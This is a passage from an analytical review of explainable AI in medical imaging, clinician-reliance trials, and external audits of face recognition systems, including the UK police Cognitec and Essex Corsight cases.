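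Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, share her doubts about existing explanations but draw a different conclusion. They recommend thorough testing, inside and outside the hospital that supplied the training data, as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. Doctors already prescribe some drugs based on trial results, even though nobody fully understands how those drugs work.

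The randomisation and planted-shortcut experiments support both sides' criticism of heat maps, but they don't show that interpretable designs do better. Because of leakage, a concept model can have a readable list of concepts and still depend on something else. The label "interpretable" can also cover quite different designs. Mondal and Jagtap describe a transformer with a second component that learns, during training, to imitate the main one's predictions and to show which patches mattered. That component does well on deletion and insertion tests, but it still only imitates the main one, so Rudin's argument applies to it as much as to LIME. Accuracy can also suffer, as it did with the B-cos networks that Hesse and colleagues tested on damaged images, though these were only one kind of design.

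The way researchers validated the explanations supports the case for testing. Adebayo and colleagues established that a network relied on a hospital tag by adding the tag to images and watching the answers change, which requires no explanation method or internal access. The search for groups on which a model does poorly also uses only the model's results. But in both cases somebody had to name the tag or the attribute first. The COVID-19 study is the strongest evidence against relying on tests from new hospitals, because a network that uses a shortcut present in all of them would pass. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of the same network, which were indistinguishable on the ordinary test, are also evidence against relying on test results alone.

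So each approach fails where nobody has thought of the misleading feature. A model restricted to named concepts could exclude such a feature without anyone identifying it, which would be an advantage over testing, but only if the concepts don't leak. Researchers would have to test for leaks, ideally by changing the image, for instance by removing a scanner's mark, while leaving every named concept as it was. They could run the same test on an opaque model. The most useful experiment for settling the dispute would train both kinds of model on the same data, give the developers of each the same time to find faults, and compare the models in hospitals that neither group had seen. None of the experiments above made that comparison.

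## Studies of people deciding whether to trust a vision model

A correct explanation is of little use to a hospital if its doctors still accept the model's mistakes. To test whether people do this, researchers show them images with a model's answers, give some participants explanations as well, and compare everyone's final decisions with the correct answers.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the model in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often their final answer matches the model's, and joint accuracy is how often their final answer is correct. People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers, so high trust and high agreement are justified only if the model is usually right.

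For a yes-or-no decision,

joint accuracy = a × F(right) + (1 − a) × (1 − F(wrong))

Here a is the model's accuracy, F(right) is the share of its right answers that people follow, and F(wrong) is the share of its wrong answers that they follow. In an invented example, suppose doctors follow 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these shares to 95% and 80%.

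| Model's accuracy | Agreement: without explanation, then with | Joint accuracy: without explanation, then with |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5%, 93.5% | 82.5%, 87.5% |
| 80% | 76%, 92% | 80%, 80% |
| 60% | 67%, 89% | 75%, 65% |

Agreement rises in every row, but joint accuracy falls by ten points where the model is right only 60% of the time, as it might be at a new hospital. In a trial at the first hospital, the same explanation would have appeared helpful.

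Explanations can make people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect, because they supply reasons for whatever answer the model gave, and readers often can't check the reasons. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern among 308 people using a text model. However, participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or the model gave sources.

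Questionnaires can fail to show that people trust a model when it is wrong. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 88% thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. A fall in stated trust can be a good sign if the advice is wrong, and *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites two studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust in such cases. Of the 13 studies in the review that compared performance with and without explanations, five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse.

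### Biased models with their bias on display

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

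Each clinician was to judge two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations as well and 231 to see none. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
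| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it can't rule out that explanations recovered more than half of that loss.

In this study the explanations did reveal the model's fault, unlike many of the heat maps in the planted-shortcut experiments. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To benefit, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bone, realise that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and discount the model's answer.

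Explanations also added little when nobody had biased the model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with the model's prediction and 88.5% accurate when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

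### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether people can recognise a model's errors from its explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Some used Grad-CAM heat maps, and others used BagNet, ProtoPNet or ProtoTree, which are models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, while the other two compare regions with stored patches from training images.

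In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names to stop participants from relying on what they already knew. These are the results for photographs of birds.

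| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked when the model was right | Correct answer picked when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Grad-CAM helped people pick the correct answer when the model was right, but when the model was wrong and they most needed help, they did about as well as if they had guessed.

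The interpretable designs didn't solve the problem either, which matters for Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should use such models. People's ratings of how similar two patches looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's similarity scores (0.06). A person can follow each step of such a model and still disagree with the comparisons behind it. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test was unfair to prototype models because it hid the strength of each match and didn't follow the models' actual procedure. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the displays because the full ones overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

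A more general weakness is that the studies had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, because the class names were hidden. The results therefore show that people believed most wrong predictions, but not that the explanations caused the belief. Some participants may have assumed that a computer would be right.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be on average 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

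### When a fair model makes a less fair team

The people using a model can also change how fair its results are. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. Their main results cover the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who passed an attention check and diagnosed at least ten images.

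For each photograph, the doctors named up to three diseases, then saw the model's suggestion and could revise their list. The suggestion was only the name of a disease, so the experiment did not test explanations. The standard model was right on 47% of images, with similar accuracy across skin tones.

On the eight main diseases, its advice raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% and that of primary-care physicians from 13% to 22%. Although an audit of the model alone would have found it fair, its advice widened the primary-care physicians' accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin by five points (P = 0.008, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly one to nine points). The dermatologists' gap didn't change significantly. Groh and colleagues suggest that primary-care physicians may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so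 find it harder to judge the model's suggestions.

Over-reliance was rare. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. The order of the buttons mattered about as much as the advice did. Moving "Update my top prediction" from the top to the bottom lowered joint accuracy by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians.

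Xuhai Xu and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. A model balanced across skin tones improved accuracy and reduced disparities when 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and 153 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin conditions. According to Digital Health Insights, participants saw the model's prediction alone, with text from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions.

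HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that all the explanations improved lay people's accuracy, largely because people deferred to the AI. The language model's text made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the invented example above. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians were more resistant, but they too deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view. This may help explain why Groh and colleagues saw so little over-reliance, since their doctors always answered first.

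### Could better explanations help?

One reply to these results is that the explanations were poor, and that a doctor may find a written argument easier to check than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older multimodal model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images.

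| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists working alone, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

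A range in the last column means that the share depended on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists rated the three kinds of output as similarly helpful, so their ratings again did not reflect the difference in accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures support this when it is compared with the ranked list, but not with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed about as many wrong answers with either. Part of the advantage over the plain diagnosis came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant in cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnoses were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, too few to say much about how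 doctors handle its errors. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so on these cases they would have gained most by copying it.

Another approach is to check the explanation before anyone relies on it. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, asked people to decide whether a multimodal model's answer was right without seeing the image, as a blind user might have to. They gave each explanation a score:

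score = share of its visual details that a second model confirms × how strongly it supports the chosen answer over the alternatives

Thirty people judged each version of the display. On questions about everyday photographs, showing the score beside the explanation raised the accuracy of their judgements by 11.1 points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude "unsure" responses. He and colleagues have yet to test the method with blind people. Relabelling the score as general "AI confidence" made little difference, so users seem to respond to the number itself. They could be misled if the checking model became unreliable on unfamiliar images.

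Explanations designed for one specialty may also help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations based on features dermatologists use raised their accuracy by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI advice alone. There is less evidence for models built to be understood. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a trial with only six eye doctors, three of whom co-wrote the study.

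### How the set-up affects the result

Training users is the other common proposal, and experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. But years of reading mammograms differ from a short course on AI errors, and none of the trials above compared users who had taken such a course with users who hadn't.

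The radiologists in that experiment over-relied on the model far more than the doctors in Groh and colleagues' study, who learned the right answer after every image and so could see how often their model was wrong. Hospitals rarely provide such quick feedback.

Experimenters also decide how often the model errs. Half of the AI-assisted cases in Jabbour and colleagues' trial used a biased model, which is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice. When a is 1 in the formula above, making people agree with the model more often can only raise joint accuracy, so these studies couldn't have detected over-reliance. If a trial reports F(right) and F(wrong) separately, a hospital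 can more easily apply its results by using its own estimate of the model's accuracy.

Even those two shares may not hold in real work. In most of these experiments, people judged written cases or single images, with little practice and no patient to examine. The dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study included the right disease among their three guesses only 38% of the time, which the researchers attribute partly to having just one photograph per case. A doctor who used a model for months might learn its weaknesses or stop checking its answers.

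The shares may also change when the data shift. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that studies of people working with AI have rarely examined distribution shift. It cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on a model for out-of-distribution cases, even though it was less accurate on them. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) tested interactive explanations on tasks that included predicting reoffending. People found the AI more useful with these explanations, but their decisions improved little. Neither result comes from medical images, and none of the medical trials above compared doctors' reliance on familiar images with their reliance on images from a new hospital or scanner.

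## Audits of closed vision systems from outside

In the trials of doctors, the researchers chose the models and knew when each one was wrong. A police force or hospital that buys a closed system has only the vendor's figures unless someone outside the company tests it. Buolamwini and Gebru showed in *Gender Shades* (2018) that outsiders can run such tests with query access and a well-chosen set of photographs.

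### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The services labelled a face as male or female, which is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so the researchers gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They recorded each person's gender and skin type, then compared error rates for women and men with lighter and darker skin, four groups in all.

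The services were wrong on 6.3% to 12.1% of faces overall, but on less than 1% of lighter-skinned men and 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by gender alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's service was wrong for 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, so a difference in photography could have produced the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison within South Africa's parliament, and the pattern remained.

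Raji and Buolamwini retested the services in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using the same portraits and adding two vendors.

| Service | Error for darker women: first audit | Error for darker women: August 2018 | Error for lighter men: August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
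| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three vendors named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. The two companies added in the second audit still had error rates for darker women similar to the first three vendors' original rates, which suggests that being named made a difference. But the evidence is limited to five companies, and a vendor that knew how the test worked could have improved its score on portraits of politicians more than its service in general.

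### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST, the US standards institute, is better placed to audit closed vision systems than an ordinary customer. Developers give it compiled software, which it runs on its own computers with government photographs that it doesn't release. NIST can't see how an algorithm works, but a developer can't train on the test images or send NIST special answers over the internet.

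NIST's main report on demographic differences in face recognition, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. At a fixed threshold, the rate at which an algorithm wrongly matched photographs of two different people often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In one-to-one comparisons, this rate tended to be highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. It was also higher for women than for men. The rate at which algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

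The size of these gaps depended heavily on the algorithm, and some algorithms that search a large database had barely any difference in false positives. NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes results for each one submitted. The 2019 factors describe algorithms of that time, so a buyer today needs the result for the exact version on offer.

### One threshold and six groups of people

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face from a source such as a shop's camera. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, using an algorithm from Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains the full results.

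The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some were in the style of custody photographs, and others were selfies or pictures from phones and ordinary cameras. The laboratory mixed the volunteers' reference photographs with about 180,000 custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, divided equally between Asian, Black and white women and men. The database contained the right person in 3,513 searches and did not in another 3,914.

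Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the algorithm returns only database images that score above a threshold. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but a search for someone who isn't in the database always returns a list of strangers. The table shows how often searches for people not in the database returned someone (FPIR) and, in the last row, how often searches for people in the database returned the right person (TPIR).

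| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPIR, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| FPIR, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| FPIR, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| FPIR, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| FPIR, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| FPIR, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
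| FPIR, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| TPIR, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Everyone faces the same threshold, but the scores aren't distributed in the same way for every group. If the algorithm gives pairs of different Black women higher scores than pairs of different white women, more of the first kind will pass any fixed threshold. A search then multiplies the difference, because it makes many comparisons. If f is the chance that one comparison between strangers passes the threshold, and a search makes N independent comparisons,

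FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Most false matches come from the same group as the person searched for, so N here is roughly the 30,000 images of that group. At a threshold of 0.80, the table's figures imply an f of about one in 290,000 for Black women and one in 30 million for white women. Over a whole search, the chance of at least one false match is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women.

Separate thresholds for each group could equalise the rates. White women have an FPIR of 3.2% at a threshold of 0.75, and interpolation suggests that Black women would reach the same rate at about 0.83. But officers would first have to decide the ethnicity and sex of an unknown person in a photograph, and their mistakes would create a new kind of error.

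Raising the threshold for everyone removes the false positives but creates a gap between groups in the true positive identification rate (TPIR). At a threshold of 0.90, the algorithm found 99.0% of the Asian men who were in the database but only 83.0% of the Black men. Of the five thresholds, 0.85 came closest to equal treatment on both measures, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of at most 1.2% and a TPIR of at least 95.3% in every group.

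These rates come from few people. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error for their 9.9% is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The rate for white women comes from about 800 searches, so 0.1% is roughly one false match. It is well established that Black women had more false matches (the difference from Black men alone has p < 0.001), but the estimate of "a hundred times more than white women" is unreliable. The ratio also depends on the setting. It is about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, while the gap in percentage points grows.

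A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, not the unknown person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated which groups would be wrongly ranked first, at a threshold of 0.70, if the faces searched for had the same mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women are about 1% of those arrested and would be 9% of the false first matches. For Asian men the shares are 7% and 27%, and for white men 69% and 29%. The laboratory points out that the mix of faces searched for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does. That is true of its examples, but with a fair algorithm each group's two shares would have been much closer.

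### What the police and regulators did

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to documents Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports a slightly different chronology, later given by the police inspectorate, in which the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold later that month.

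The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. In its *Summary*, it acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. It also announced that it had bought a replacement, and stressed that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office claimed in the *Summary* that the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches "at the operational setting". In the laboratory's table, the system reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below. If the claim comes from that table, the police were using a setting at which about one in ten searches, or more, for a Black woman who was not in the database returned someone else.

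The day after publication, the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney asked for "urgent clarity". Although the test was done by an outside body, those who commissioned it controlled who heard about the findings.

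In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published a report on an investigation requested by the Home Office. Police had kept using the system while the replacement was being tested, and were making more than 300,000 search requests a year. The inspectorate's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, credits police with taking steps against bias but calls for more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. The inspectors found that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries, and made 16 recommendations.

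In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the technology that they took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, which quotes the full report. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reads the report as finding that some officers treated the match score as entirely accurate. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right, and the chance differs between groups. If one searched face in ten belonged to someone in the database, then at the laboratory's rates for that threshold, about 99% of the searches for white women that returned anyone would include the right person, compared with about 53% for Black women.

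Checks on how officers used the system were also patchy. National rules require forces to audit 1% of their search records. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more, LBC reports. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none. Many forces could not show whether the searches helped solve crimes. Biometric Update quotes the inspectors as saying they "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. With records this incomplete, the lack of a proven case is weak evidence that the bias contributed to none.

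### How much access does an audit need?

The laboratory found the bias by submitting photographs and reading the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that such testing misses too much. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also can't tell from queries alone whether the model or a filter in front of it caused an odd result. And a developer who knows the test cases can change the system's answers to them without fixing the fault.

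Casper and colleagues therefore also want auditors to have "white-box" access to a model's internals, which would let them retrain it, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Companies object that this would expose their secrets, so Casper and colleagues describe safeguards, such as an interface that lets auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. Auditors could also work in secure rooms under legal duties of confidentiality.

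Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor takes a claim, such as "this system meets the legal standard", and gathers evidence that could refute it. Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least query access, because a system's outputs are direct evidence of how it behaves, and queries reveal less about trade secrets and private data than other forms of access do. Queries also make it easier to run the same test on many vendors' systems. They propose that any further access depend on what the particular claim requires.

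The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Cen and Alur call query access a minimum and Casper and colleagues accept that it is useful. But Cen and Alur think the auditor should have to justify asking for the weights, by saying which claim can't be tested without them. Casper and colleagues would instead match access to the level of scrutiny people want, and they regard an audit by queries alone as weak scrutiny even if it finds nothing wrong.

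Much of this difference comes from the kind of failure each considers. Casper and colleagues worry about hidden faults and dormant abilities, especially in language models, which no list of test questions is long enough to rule out. A fairness gap is an average over many ordinary cases, so even an auditor who has the weights needs a large, well-chosen sample of outputs to measure it.

The Cognitec case supports the "outside-the-box" half of Casper and colleagues' argument better than the "white-box" half. The most important information that the public and the regulator (the ICO) lacked was the threshold in use, the earlier test results and a record of what happened after each match. The Home Office or the police held all of it, and none of it required access to the network's internals. The ICO has audited five police forces' data protection practices, and its *Facial recognition in policing*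 reports that the forces generally had a documented lawful basis but still needed to make significant improvements. Documents alone aren't enough, though, because an audit of this kind can show that a force has the right policies without giving an error rate for any group.

### Images that don't match the deployment

The volunteers' photographs were sharp, with uncropped faces and about 200 pixels between the eyes. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that officers upload blurred photographs and frames with several faces. The National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality can affect scores, so the threshold may need adjusting for each use.

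In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers TPIR by 1.6 points. When the police briefly raised their own threshold, by an undisclosed amount, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. The lost matches may have been mostly false, in which case the higher threshold worked as intended. Or the true matches may have scored lower than in the test because the pictures were worse, in which case the forces had a legitimate complaint. The two percentages fit either explanation, so someone would have to check a sample of the lost matches to see how many were correct.

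Poor images seem to explain why only 2% of Police Scotland's 4,006 facial recognition searches in 2023–24 returned a potential match, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Matches may be counted differently in the Scottish figures than in other figures.

The police database is also larger, with 19 million images, so N in the formula for FPIR is about 105 times as large as in the test. If the comparisons were independent and the mix of people were the same, a rate of 0.1% would become about 10%, and a rate of 9.9% would approach 100%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on a few faces, and the police database doesn't have equal numbers in each group. But the test's rates, and the ratios between them, don't apply directly to the live system.

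### Versions and settings that change

An audit's results apply to the version that the auditor tested. By late 2018, the first *Gender Shades* figure for Microsoft was too high by a factor of about 14, because a newer version performed better. An update can also widen a gap, and a customer who only has query access may not know that the vendor has updated the system.

Police software changes more slowly. The database had used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software since November 2021, so the algorithm had been in use for almost four years when the laboratory reported on it. But the threshold changed twice within weeks, and lowering it from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the false positive rate for Black women from 1.2% to 9.9%. A useful audit record therefore includes the threshold as well as the version number, and the system should be tested again if either changes.

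The replacement algorithm will need its own audit. The Home Office states that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but the police might choose other settings. A test with as few as 60 people in a group could also find no significant variation despite a difference of several percentage points. A good result would not apply to other vendors' systems, such as the Corsight system that Essex Police has used on live video.

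### A gap without a cause

In its 2019 report, NIST found that several algorithms developed in China had no raised false positive rate for East Asian faces. This may be because their developers trained them on more of those faces, but NIST had no access to the training data and couldn't check.

Cognitec's gap could have several causes. The algorithm's training data may have included too few Black women, or cameras may record less detail on darker skin. The volunteers' ages may also have contributed. At a threshold of 0.80, people aged 42 and over had an FPIR of 0.1%, compared with between 2.2% and 5.2% for the younger age bands. If the white volunteers happened to be older, age would explain part of the apparent difference between ethnic groups. It can't explain all of it, because only about a quarter of the 401 volunteers were 42 or older, so at least 68 of the 168 white volunteers were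 younger. If age alone mattered, the white group's rate would have been at least 0.9%, but it was 0.04%.

The results are also hard to explain by skin colour or sex alone. Black men had a rate of 0.4% at that setting, far below the 9.9% for Black women, while Asian men's rate was somewhat higher than Asian women's, though that difference could be chance. Each possible cause has its own remedy, from new training data to better cameras, whereas raising the threshold lowers the rates without removing the cause. An auditor could narrow the list of causes with queries alone, for example by comparing women of the same age, or by darkening and brightening the same photographs to see how the scores change. Only the vendor's records or a retrained model could show whether the training data were at fault.

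## Field trials and incidents with deployed systems

An outside audit tests a system on photographs the auditor chose. When a police force or clinic uses a system, the results also depend on its cameras, the lighting, the people in view and what staff do with each output. Essex Police's live facial recognition is a well-documented example, because two research teams tested the software and found very different success rates.

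Live facial recognition alerts an operator when a face in a video feed appears to match one on a watchlist. Essex Police has regularly used software from the Israeli company Corsight since August 2024. The force's watchlists list about 2,000 people on average, including suspects, people wanted by the courts and missing people at risk of harm.

### A threshold borrowed from another vendor

British public bodies must consider how their policies affect different groups. Big Brother Watch obtained an early version of Essex Police's equality assessment, in which the force said the threshold would be "at 0.6 or above" to keep false positives equitable. That figure came from tests of NEC's software, which police in London and South Wales use, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each vendor uses its own scale, so 0.6 in NEC's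 software doesn't correspond to 60 in Corsight's. In the current version, *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026) accepts that a threshold is specific to the software. The force has used 55 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100.

The current version also relies on vendor figures that it attributes to NIST. In those figures, Corsight's false match rate for comparisons of two faces ranged from one in 2,000 for White women to about one in 909 for Black women. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited. Even if the figures are correct, they describe a much more lenient match threshold than police can use. At one false match per 1,000 independent comparisons, a watchlist of 2,000 would set off an alert for about 86% of passers-by. The gap between groups could be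 different at a stricter threshold.

### Two tests, 51% and 89%

*Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (March 2026), by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, uses a February 2025 test in which 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory instead ran the software on video from 2022 that it had already used to test NEC's product. All identification rates below are for a threshold of 55.

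| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Chelmsford, February 2025 | Four days in London and one in Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 volunteers, with about ten walks each |
| Listed people identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and White people | Black people identified about 10 points more often | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Men and women | Men identified more often | 90.3% and 88.4% |
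| Ethnic difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |

The 39-point difference in the overall rate is far too large to be due to chance. If each actor counts once, the standard error of the Cambridge figure is under four points.

The two studies' findings on ethnicity conflict less than they seem to. The laboratory's estimate of the gap between Black and White people is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. The same difference in scores also produces a smaller gap when nearly everyone passes the threshold. For example, if similarity scores follow a bell curve and Black people's scores are higher by a quarter of a standard deviation, the gap is about ten points where half of people pass but about five where 89% do. A five-point gap would be statistically significant in only about six out of ten tests like the laboratory's.

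Both studies found that the system recognised Black men best. In the laboratory's test, it identified 94.3% of them and 86.5% of White men. Based on the published standard errors, that difference would remain narrowly significant after a conservative correction for the 15 possible pairs of groups. The laboratory tested all six groups together and found no significant variation (p = 0.15). Neither calculation separates ethnicity from filming conditions, because more Black participants attended on 28 July, when the system did best.

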